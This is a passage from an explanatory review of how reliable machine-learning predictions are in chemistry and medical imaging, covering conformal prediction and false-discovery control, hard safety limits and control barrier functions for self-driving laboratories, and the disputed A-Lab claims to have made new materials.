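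The similarity rule fails inside the domain when a small structural change alters activity sharply. *GraphCliff* (2025) defines activity cliffs as similar compounds that act on the same protein with very different potency. An extra methyl group, for instance, might stop a molecule from fitting into the pocket where it binds. The altered molecule is still close to the training data, so the rule accepts the prediction. On one protein with many cliffs, structural distance had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the difference in activity. According to *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026), models are least accurate around cliffs, and most benchmarks report average errors, which do not measure this.

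*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) used 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by one small change to try to predict activity cliffs. The model's first choice for the position most prone to a cliff was right 53% of the time, against 27% for random guessing. Predicting which change to make there was much harder. The rank correlation was 0.27, and for molecules with new core structures it was −0.31, meaning the predicted rankings tended to run opposite to the actual ones.

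### Unfamiliar medical images

Out-of-distribution detection means trying to recognise inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. For images, a detector uses the features computed by a neural network instead of a chemical fingerprint, and flags an image when its features are too far from those of the training images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) distinguishes far cases, which are a different type of image, from near cases, which show a disease absent from the training data in the usual type of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives examples of far cases in eye clinics, where software that reads retinal photographs can receive photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays. Clinics take retinal photographs in a standardised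 way, so a chest X-ray should stand out.

Near cases are harder to recognise. For example, a retinal photograph of a disease missing from the training data has the usual colours, framing and sharpness, and may differ from a photograph of a healthy eye only in one small patch. The model may have learned no feature that responds to that patch. This is the same problem as with the cats and dogs, and it resembles an activity cliff, since a small difference in the input completely changes its meaning.

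A detector can also flag a scan because of the scanner rather than the patient. *CURE-OOD* (2026) separates CT scans by exposure time and X-ray tube current, and finds that these settings systematically shift the outputs of models that predict survival. A flagged scan may therefore show an ordinary tumour. If a new scanner triggers many alarms, the hospital should test the model on that scanner's images, because referring every patient would not show whether the predictions are still accurate.

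### Conformal prediction step by step

A similarity rule accepts or rejects a case but gives no error rate. Conformal prediction, which works with any model, produces a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose a chemist wants to use a model to predict whether molecules are toxic, with a target of 90%. She sets aside a calibration set of 99 molecules of known toxicity that the model was not trained on. She gives each molecule a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true answer. The score is near 0 when the model is confident and right, and near 1 when it is confident and wrong. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

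If the cutoff is 0.70, the set for a new molecule includes every answer that scores at most 0.70, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 92%, the set contains only "toxic". If it gives "toxic" 55%, the set contains both answers, and the molecule needs a laboratory test.

This works because, if the new molecule is no different in kind from the 99 calibration molecules, the score for its true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. At 90 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the true answer.

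Formally, P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new case, Y its true answer, C(X) the set and α the permitted error rate, here 0.1. Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that a model answers. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and new cases is equally likely. Random draws from one pool are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

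Exchangeability can fail even within one hospital. Cells on the same microscope slide resemble each other, so 99 cells from three slides carry less information than 99 cells from 99 slides. *PathoSafe*, a study of software for detecting pathogens, found that a guarantee calculated cell by cell held in only 20% of new splits of a public microscopy dataset.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, a particular laboratory's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% would not be unusual.

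Coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, overall coverage is 90%, but 55 of the 100 patients with the rare form get a set that omits the right answer. A hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each group if it has named the groups in advance and has enough cases in each. At a 90% target, a group needs at least nine calibration cases for a cutoff to exist.

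The 90% guarantee is an average across patients, so it does not mean that a particular patient's set has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose there are two possible answers, and 500 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both. Those sets cannot be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors could occur among the other 500 patients, who each get a single answer. A doctor who acts only on single answers would then be wrong 20% of the time.

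Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, predicted whether drugs damage the liver, using a dataset of 475 molecules. Their version of conformal prediction gives each molecule a set of possible answers and can widen that set for molecules unlike the training data. The sets included the correct answer for 94.9% of held-out molecules, against a target of 90%. But they contained 1.6 answers on average out of a possible two, so at least 60% of the molecules got both "harmful" and "harmless". On two outside datasets, the sets included the correct answer for 89.1% and 80.1% of molecules. With 140 molecules in one dataset and 216 in the other, chance could explain the first shortfall but hardly the second.

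### Limiting false leads on a shortlist

Drug developers usually need a shortlist of molecules to test rather than an answer for every molecule. But choosing the highest scores from a large library also selects molecules that the model scored too high by mistake. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced conformal selection, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false leads among the chosen candidates.

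Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) set out the procedure in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*. With the scoring rule they recommend, a candidate's p-value is one plus the number of inactive calibration compounds that the model rated at least as highly, divided by one plus the size of the calibration set. If four of 999 calibration compounds are inactive and scored at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. A low p-value means that the model seldom rates an inactive compound so highly.

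A fixed limit on p-values isn't enough, because a limit of 0.05 would admit about 500 of 10,000 inactive compounds. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore sorts the k candidates by p-value and compares the one at rank r with r × α / k. It finds the last candidate below its limit and selects that one and all those ranked above it. Here are five candidates with a target of 20%:

| Candidate | p-value | Limit | Selected |
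|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.04 | Yes |
| B | 0.03 | 0.08 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.16 | No |
| E | 0.60 | 0.20 | No |

Bai and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets from the drug company Merck, with between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds each. They randomly split each dataset 100 times and set targets from 10% to 50% for the share of false leads. On the full datasets, the average share stayed within the target every time. An older method, eCounterscreen, often exceeded its target, especially on small datasets, and generally found no more good compounds than the method they tested.

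The random splits made the calibration and test compounds exchangeable by design, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for its usefulness on new chemistry. Merck had split the data by date, which would have been a harder test, but Bai and colleagues used only the training portion because they needed the true activities. They acknowledge that exchangeability may fail when chemists favour certain structures.

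A change in the share of inactive compounds can also break the limit on false leads. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows that the limit holds if inactive compounds score alike in the calibration data and the new library, and are at least as common in the calibration data. Published data often contain many active compounds, while a raw library contains few. If half the calibration compounds are inactive but 99% of the library is, the p-values of inactive candidates are about half as large as they should be, and a 10% target could allow nearly 20% false leads.

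The false discovery rate is also only an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses. A method would meet a 10% target if nine of its shortlists had no false leads and a tenth had only false leads. A company that can afford to test just one shortlist could end up with the tenth.

### Why novelty and reliability conflict

Researchers in discovery look for things unlike past data, where these guarantees are weakest. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* estimates that there are more than 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, of which suppliers stock about 13 million. Calibration data can resemble only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules.

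Pearce and Ibrahim measured the conflict between filtering out unfamiliar molecules and generating new ones. At a similarity threshold of 0.35, the applicability domain included all the generated molecules with rings that copied known ones and 81.2% of those that varied a known odorant's core structure, but only 35.4% of those with entirely new cores. It included just 33.0% of the generated molecules whose cores the model had never seen but that occur in an outside catalogue of odorants. A strict filter would have discarded most of the molecules that best showed the generator's ability to go beyond its training data.

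*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) describes a search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely. The screening automatically gives low priority to any candidate outside the range the model was built for. This avoids long calculations on candidates whose predictions are unreliable, but extreme materials are rare by definition, and the screening may set aside some of the best ones.

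However, a molecule can be novel and still be familiar to the model. About a quarter of Pearce and Ibrahim's molecules were inside the domain but had no close match in either of two large reference collections. A team can look at these molecules first, although each still resembles some odorant in the training set.

### Reweighting the calibration data

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. If a type of molecule is three times as common among the candidates as in the calibration set, each calibration molecule of that type counts three times. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) explain in *KMM-CP* that this restores the guarantee if the weights are exactly right and the relation between structure and property has not changed. But researchers have to estimate the weights, and when the candidates and the calibration set barely overlap, a few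 cases receive most of the weight. If one of 99 calibration cases receives half the total weight, the set provides only about as much information as four equally weighted cases.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset, with coverage targets from 50% to 90%. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points.

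| Dataset | No weights | Their weights | Their weights, half the molecules left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting helped a lot on two datasets and much less on the third. The best results came from leaving out the half of the molecules that the calibration data supported least, which brings back the original conflict. Badly estimated weights can also widen the gap. On the HIV data, a common estimation method increased it from 18.5 to 29.7 points.

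Medical data can be even harder. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, aimed for 95% coverage on patients from a different cohort but reached 84.7%, both with and without weights. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that even successful weighting restores only average coverage. Coverage for particular kinds of patient can remain poor.

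*TxConformal*, by Jin, Huang and colleagues, provides the most encouraging evidence. It corrects for shift using the internal representations of AI models, and it kept false positives under control in six drug discovery tasks. When used to select stable proteins with a 10% target, it found about ten times as many as the baseline methods. In a new search for antibiotics, its predicted number of false positives agreed closely with the laboratory results. A forecast made before the experiments is stronger evidence than a test on another split of old data, though this was a single search.

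### Exploring in small steps

A laboratory can also move away from familiar molecules gradually and test some at every stage, so that each round supplies calibration data for the next. But each round's results determine what the laboratory tests next, so the data are no longer exchangeable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses it by limiting how far each new round may depart from what has already proved safe. The later *High Probability Risk Control* aims to make the weights on the calibration data easier to estimate and to keep risk low with high probability instead of only on average, which matters to a laboratory that will run the search once.

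*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) takes a looser approach and penalises a molecule generator for straying far from its training data. Neither a penalty nor a strict limit removes the problem of activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect. Finding the cliffs requires experiments, but a model can reduce how many are needed. Cuccarese estimates that predicting the sensitive positions cuts the number a chemist must explore from 3.1 to 2.1 per molecule.

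### Spending experiments on uncertain candidates

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, propose sorting compounds into regions instead of labeling each one "accept" or "reject", and reserving the most uncertain for further tests. On 15 chemical datasets, their method controlled the false discovery rate and still found most of what it was meant to find. Its guarantee for small samples again requires exchangeability.

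A simpler version, which needs no new theory, is to test some candidates drawn at random from outside the applicability domain. A laboratory with capacity for 100 tests could use 80 on the best candidates inside the domain and 20 on random candidates outside it. If two of the 20 are active, the hit rate outside the domain is probably between 1% and 32%. That range is wide, but it comes from measurements rather than extrapolation, and the 20 results can be added to the next calibration set. The selection has to be random because testing only the highest-scoring candidates outside the domain would not give a fair estimate for the rest.

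Although a clinic cannot choose patients for their value as experiments, it can have a doctor fully diagnose those who are unlike the patients in the model's data. Adding the confirmed results to the calibration data makes later patients with the same condition less unfamiliar.

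## Hard limits between a plan and a laboratory robot

Testing an uncertain candidate usually means making it first. In a self-driving laboratory, software plans the experiment, robots run it and the results shape the next plan, so a procedure may start before any chemist has read it. The laboratory therefore needs limits on what the robot can physically do, whatever the model proposes.

### From text to moving parts

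*UniLabOS* (2025) presents an operating system for these laboratories that turns a person's typed request into robot actions. A language model looks up what is on the robot's deck, plans the steps, picks a software tool for each one and fills in numbers such as volumes. Other software turns each step into device commands. For "add 10 mL of solvent to the reactor", it finds a route through the tubing, assigns pumps and valves, and splits the volume into two strokes if the syringe holds only 5 mL. Sensors then report back, and the system updates its record of what each vessel contains.

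Software can easily check that a command is well formed, meaning that the reactor exists, the volume is a number and the unit is right. But "add 10 mL to flask B" passes that check even if flask B is almost full or holds something that reacts violently with the solvent. The order of steps matters too. After filling a well, a pipette has to rise before it moves sideways. If a model swaps those two steps, the code is still valid, but the tip hits the wall of the well. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this gap between valid commands and safe ones the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

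### Whether models recognise the hazards

Hard limits matter more because the models that write the procedures do not reliably identify hazards. *LabSafety Bench* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, tests this ability with 765 multiple-choice and 3,128 open-ended questions. In one scenario, a technician working in a fume hood mixes chemicals that release toxic gas, with cardboard boxes stacked nearby. One model listed a chemical spill and a blocked escape route as the hazards but omitted the gas. None of the 19 models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, scored above 70% on the open-ended hazard questions, although the commercial models did well on multiple choice.

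Those models are now old, and the published scores don't cover their successors. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran a different test on somewhat newer models. They filmed 164 tasks through a laboratory robot's cameras and asked the models to find the hazards and write a safe plan. For the most dangerous tasks, this meant refusing.

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
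| Multiple-choice accuracy | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| Plans that passed | 85.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Higher-risk tasks rated too safe | 5.5% | 32.9% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors in the scenes, and people found 85%. More than half of the factors GPT-5.2 flagged were not on the annotators' list, so a laboratory that stopped work for every flag would get little done.

The gap between models and people is much smaller in *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses open-ended questions about real photographs, spectra and laboratory records. On 100 questions about organic synthesis, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%, compared with 45.9% for five PhD participants and 31.0% for five undergraduates. The benchmark is weak evidence about hazards, because most of its questions concern what a chemist should conclude or do next and only 21 of the 756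 deal with experimental safety.

*Safe-SDL* cites LabSafety Bench to argue that hard limits are essential because models cannot judge danger. That argument weakens as models improve. A more durable argument is that skilled people also make mistakes (the PhD participants lost more than half the points), and that pumps, valves and sensors can fail even when the plan is perfect. Chemical plants, for example, have relief valves even though trained engineers run them.

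### Operating limits as constraints

*Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions under which a car is designed to drive itself. In a laboratory, the state x is a list of everything the system tracks, including temperatures, pressures, arm positions, stocks of chemicals and progress through the procedure. Each operating limit is a function of that state, and the system is within its limits when

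c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i.

For a reactor that must stay below 80 °C, the function is c₁ = T − 80. At 70 °C it equals −10, so the limit holds. For a 100 mL flask that may hold at most 80 mL, the function is c₂ = V − 80, and a plan that would bring the volume to 85 mL gives +5 and fails. Other functions can keep a robot arm out of a zone or forbid a step until an earlier one has finished. A simple program can evaluate all of them before each command, without any information about how the model arrived at its plan.

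Hard limits are weakest where nobody has written a rule. Suppose a laboratory keeps a table of chemicals that must not be combined, and a plan combines two that are not in it. If the program permits every pair the table does not forbid, it will let the plan through even if the pair is dangerous. The fail-safe choice is to permit only pairs listed as safe, so that a missing entry blocks an experiment instead. This is frustrating for a laboratory whose purpose is to try new combinations, and the same conflict arises with molecules outside a model's applicability domain.

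A system can also be within every limit when it is already too late to keep it there. A reactor at 79 °C with the heater at full power is still within its limit but will soon exceed it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a safety envelope, the set of states from which the system can be guaranteed to stay within its limits.

### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function keeps the system inside the envelope by restricting how fast it may approach the edge. The function h(x) measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller must satisfy

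dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a rate constant that someone has to choose. (*Safe-SDL* allows more general functions of h on the right-hand side and gives this as a common choice.)

For the 80 °C limit, h = 80 − T. As the temperature rises, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T). Take γ = 0.1 per minute, and suppose the model asks for heating at 3 °C per minute throughout:

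| Temperature | Fastest heating allowed (°C per minute) | What the reactor does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 6 | Heats at 3, as requested |
| 50 °C | 3 | Heats at 3, as requested |
| 70 °C | 1 | Heats at 1 |
| 78 °C | 0.2 | Heats at 0.2 |
| 82 °C | −0.2 | Cools at 0.2 |

The controller chooses the permitted command u closest to the model's command, u_AI, by minimising ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to the barrier conditions for all the limits at once. With a single limit, this means taking the smaller of the model's heating rate and the highest rate the limit allows. Starting from 70 °C, a reactor heated as fast as the rule allows reaches 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79 °C after 23, and it never reaches 80 °C.

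With a larger γ, the controller slows the heating later and more sharply. At 0.5 per minute, it would allow the requested 3 °C per minute until 74 °C, then have to do all the slowing in the last six degrees. A heavy heating block that stays hot after the power drops may not respond quickly enough.

The barrier differs from an interlock, which blocks an action until stated conditions hold. An interlock might keep the heater off until the fume hood is closed and the stirrer is turning. The barrier instead reduces a command only as much as safety requires and lets the experiment go on.

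### What the guarantee depends on

The proof guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, but it applies to a model of the reactor and assumes perfect measurements and continuous control.

If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the controller lets the reactor settle at 85 °C while the reading is 80 °C. If the probe slips out of the flask and measures the room at 20 °C, the controller allows heating at 6 °C per minute indefinitely, and the failure is silent because 20 °C is a normal reading. If the controller checked only every 15 minutes, a reading of 70 °C would allow heating at 1 °C per minute, and the reactor would reach 85 °C by the next check.

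Leaving a source of heat out of the controller's model is worse than misjudging how fast the flask heats. If the flask heats twice as fast as the controller expects, it will approach 80 °C sooner but still not cross it, because the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the limit. But if a reaction adds a steady 0.5 °C per minute that the controller doesn't account for, the temperature settles at 85 °C.

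Reactions that release heat speed up as they get hotter. Suppose one heats the mixture by 2.5 °C per minute at 70 °C, and its rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, a common rule of thumb. At 70 °C the barrier condition requires 1.5 °C per minute of cooling, but the cooler can remove at most 1 °C per minute, so no command can meet the condition. Even with the heater off and the cooler at full power, the mixture passes 80 °C in about four minutes unless the reagents run out first.

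Reaction and cooling balance at about 57 °C, well below 70 °C, and above that balance point the mixture will keep heating whatever the controller does. Yet the barrier condition can still be satisfied up to about 68 °C, so for 11 degrees the software would report no problem. The definition in *Safe-SDL* rules this out, since it requires that some available command satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set. A correct barrier for this reaction would have its edge below 57 °C, but placing it there requires knowing how much heat the reaction gives off, which is often unknown for a new reaction. In that case, *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions until experiments have measured the heat.

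A laboratory can avoid the problem by limiting the amount of material instead of the temperature. Suppose a full charge of reagent would heat the flask by 100 °C if it all reacted at once. If the charge is split into 20 equal portions, each can add at most 5 °C, so one portion cannot take a flask at 70 °C past 75 °C even if the cooling fails completely. An interlock then releases the next portion only after the temperature has risen as expected and returned to 70 °C. If the temperature never rises, unreacted reagent is building up, and another portion would increase the amount that could react at once. For flash heating, which can take a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, limiting the available energy is almost the only option, because neither a person nor an ordinary controller could react in time.

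### From request to confirmation

The barrier acts on a device while it is running. Before that, *Safe-SDL* passes each command through a sequence modelled on database transactions, in which a change takes effect either completely or not at all.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Create | The model requests a change, and the system logs the request and the reasoning behind it |
| Read | The system locks the equipment so that no other task can use it, and records the sensor readings |
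| Undergo | A digital twin, a software copy of the laboratory, simulates the whole path from the current state to the target |
| Test | A program checks the simulated path against every operating limit |
| Do | The robot carries out the command while the system compares the readings with the simulation |
| Confirm | The system checks that the result matches the target, then releases the equipment |

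A failure at any stage aborts the transaction. In the framework's main example, a model proposes injecting all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, far more than the reactor can handle, so the system rejects the command and prompts the model to add the catalyst more slowly. The model then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes, and the reaction runs within its limits. Simulating the whole reaction matters because the mixture might well have ended at an acceptable temperature after the spike.

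The safety layers in *Safe-SDL* are less independent than the paper suggests. *Safe-SDL* says that a single failure must get through several independent layers before it can cause physical harm, but the simulation and the barrier function both use the same figure for the heat of a reaction. If the database understates that figure, the simulation approves the plan and the barrier function permits it. A faulty thermometer also gives both a wrong temperature. A relief valve that opens at a set pressure, or a thermostat with its own probe that cuts the heater, uses neither the figure nor the thermometer. The framework includes such passive devices for high-pressure work, and any vessel that could burst should have them.

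### Stopping without making things worse

A robot cannot undo a half-finished experiment the way a database restores an old record, because it cannot unmix two liquids. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after an abort but doesn't say what that means for a reaction in progress. *UniLabOS* updates its record of a transfer only after the devices confirm it, and otherwise rolls the record back. But if a pump stops after moving 4 of 10 mL, both the old record and the planned one are wrong. The next plan could overfill the flask or double the dose, so the system should mark the contents of both vessels as unknown until they are measured.

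Cutting all power also stops the cooling. Stopping only the stirrer is risky too, because reagent that keeps flowing in may collect as a separate layer, and all of it can react at once when someone restarts the stirrer.

The drop-by-drop plan for the catalyst has a similar weakness. A catalyst is not used up, so if the reactants are already in the flask and the cooling fails after 15 minutes, stopping the drip leaves half the catalyst driving the reaction. Slowly adding a reactant instead would be easier to abort, because the reaction dies down once the small amount in the flask is used up. A plan should therefore have to pass a second simulation, in which the equipment fails at the worst moment and the abort runs. The digital twin in *Safe-SDL* is meant to model possible failures, but the paper does not specify that it should also simulate the abort.

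Designers also have to decide what should happen when the network fails. *UniLabOS* keeps safety interlocks on computers inside the laboratory, so they still work when the connection to the cloud is down. Those computers also keep running tasks already in the queue, which is right for a reactor that needs cooling. But a remote operator's order to stop might not arrive, so there has to be a stop button in the room.

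### What has run on real equipment

*Safe-SDL* is mainly a proposal, and its first version leaves "empirical deployment results" to later versions. It describes the catalyst case as a documented intervention and points to UniLabOS as the system that put its principles into practice, but none of the four case studies in *UniLabOS* includes that intervention. The abbreviation CRUTD stands for the safety sequence above in *Safe-SDL*, but in *UniLabOS* it stands for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, a set of operations for tracking materials.

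UniLabOS locks equipment and can simulate robot movements before sending commands. In one case study it ran a two-step synthesis that yielded 5.3 g of product, but this does not show that it can block a dangerous command. It came closest to a protective intervention with a device that splits water. When dissolved solids in the water surged to 1,965 parts per million, software switched the device from a constant current of 1,500 mA to a constant voltage. The current fell to about 690 mA, which protected the catalyst from damage. In another test, the researchers disconnected the computer that ran a battery-assembly station. The scheduler paused that station's tasks, let an independent station continue and reconciled the records after reconnection.

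*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the simulation stage. It describes VERID, a system built at Google around a commercial liquid-handling robot. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before the robot runs it. When an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, the simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing, and nothing crashed.

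The workaround had a side effect that the simulation did not model. Mixing coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples and raised the dose by about 41%. The eighth tip was still dry and delivered the correct amount, so it looked like the faulty one. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry. In an earlier run, the simulation had also passed a plan that dispensed liquid at the very bottom of the wells. A person worked out from the video that dense dye had settled there and some tips had pressed against the floor.

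Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water in their experiments, so they did not test whether their system's rules would block hazardous combinations of chemicals. The experiments show that a simulator can stop mechanical mistakes on real equipment, but provide little evidence about runaway reactions.

### AutoLabs

At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a robot called Big Kahuna mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. PNNL (2026) says the robot lets researchers run 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes the software that turns a chemist's plain-language instructions into protocols for the robot. Separate language-model agents clarify the request, calculate quantities, arrange the vials, and plan the heating, stirring and timing.

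*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the safeguards. A language model compares the protocol with a checklist that covers things such as units, delays and transfers between plates, and can repeat this several times. Other software calculates quantities from a chemical database and checks the protocol against the hardware's limits. A person then reviews the protocol before the robot starts. Only the hardware check is a hard limit in the sense used here. The checklist depends on a language model's judgement, so it can miss the same problems as the model that wrote the protocol.

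The researchers tested 20 configurations of AutoLabs' agents, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The final version produced instructions that loaded onto the robot every time for the first four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. But loading only shows that the code is valid, and the robot fully carried out just two of the five experiments.

Non-experts' answers to the system's clarifying questions made its protocols less accurate than when it worked alone. Working with an expert engineer gave much better results, but the engineer still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. A missing stirring command spoils the data in a calibration sample and could let unmixed reagent build up in a reaction that gives off heat. A fixed rule that blocks reagent flow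 unless the stirrer is turning would catch that error every time and take one line of code and a sensor.

Some laboratories use a more formal translation. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, lists a system that converts published procedures into a machine-readable chemical language, then simulates and verifies them before robots carry them out. Still, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that the main concrete advance in the newest self-driving laboratories is that their parts work together, and that their other intended properties, including safety, are "still largely aspirational".

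### Reported incidents

There is little public information about accidents. *Safe-SDL* lists reactions that overwhelmed their cooling, robot collisions, chemical mix-ups that led to incompatible mixtures, and lapses in biological containment, but it gives no laboratory, date or source for any of them. It describes one case in more detail, in which a synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument could not tell the two apart, so the system continued and ended up with a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the system was choosing its next steps based on a mistaken identification of what was in the flask.

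Nobody can say whether self-driving laboratories are more or less dangerous than ordinary ones until someone counts incidents and hours worked. *Safe-SDL* proposes an international reporting system like the one in aviation. It also proposes that a laboratory earn more autonomy through a record of safe operation, "typically hundreds of successful operations". This is a weak requirement because, by the rule of three, 300 operations without an incident are still compatible with a true rate of 1%. At that rate, a laboratory that runs 1,000 operations a week would have about ten incidents every week. A record of that length can reveal frequent minor faults such as spills and collisions, but evidence that a vessel won't burst has to come from the relief valve and the limit on how much reagent goes in.

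## Withholding a discovery claim until it is checked

Physical safeguards such as relief valves can't keep a laboratory from reporting a false result. In a self-driving laboratory, software often both plans experiments and interprets the results. It compares the measurements with a list of possible explanations and picks the one that fits best. Some explanation always fits best, even when the right one is not on the list, so a program that cannot reject every explanation on the list may report a false discovery.

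Confidence scores do not prevent this if they only compare the explanations with each other. Suppose a program starts by considering three compounds equally likely. The measurements would have a probability of 10^−20 if the sample were the first compound, 10^−23 if it were the second and 10^−25 if it were the third. The program then gives the first compound a probability of 99.9%, even though that compound explains the data very poorly. A fourth compound, missing from the list, might give the same measurements a probability of 10^−4. The skin model that had to call a fungal infection either a mole or a melanoma failed in the same way.

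The fail-safe response is to withhold the claim until someone has run a check that could have refuted it. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates three stages in materials research: a computer proposes a candidate, a laboratory carries out the synthesis, and measurements confirm what the product is. A claim that the material is new needs a further check, because someone may have made it before.

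### The A-Lab claims

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them and measures the products by X-ray diffraction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They picked entries marked "theoretical" that were calculated to be stable or nearly stable. According to Chemistry World (2024), the original paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

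A-Lab identified products using neural networks trained on simulated diffraction patterns of the target and of known compounds containing its elements. It ran 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and selected the compound that the most versions chose. The confidence was the share of versions that chose it. All 100 versions chose from the same list, so high confidence did not rule out a compound missing from that list. A second program then adjusted the details of the selected compound's structure to bring the calculated pattern as close as possible to the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

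In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes how the laboratory stops and alerts a graduate student when a rack jams. A wrong identification, however, triggered no alert, and outside chemists noticed the problems only after publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the original paper classed as full successes. They concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

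| Error | Syntheses affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound is already known | 3 |

The third error comes from the way databases represent crystals. A computed structure gives every element its own positions, because the calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom. In real crystals, two elements often share a set of positions at random. Many "new" database entries are therefore ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already know. Five of A-Lab's products were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described the disordered versions in the 1980s.

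Leeman and colleagues attribute such errors to looking only for confirming evidence. If the target's calculated pattern matches the measurement, the target might be there, but a known compound or a mixture of several might match equally well. A claim of a new material needs evidence that these alternatives fit worse.

### Why a powder pattern can be ambiguous

X-rays reflect strongly from layers of atoms when λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance after which the layers repeat and 2θ the angle by which the beam turns. Each repeat distance in a crystal therefore produces a peak at a particular angle. A powder contains crystals in every orientation, so the measurement merges reflections from all directions into one line of peaks. This loses information, so different structures can produce the same pattern.

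The predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, one of A-Lab's targets, has layers that contain nickel alternating with layers that don't. This pattern repeats every 4.20 Å, which gives an X-ray diffraction peak near 21.1° at the usual wavelength of 1.54 Å. If nickel and magnesium share their positions at random, all the layers are alike on average, the repeat distance halves and that peak disappears. Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in A-Lab's data. The size of the crystal's repeating unit was about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, which matched a well-known disordered mixture of the two. A-Lab had made a powder with the right proportions of each element but without the predicted structure.

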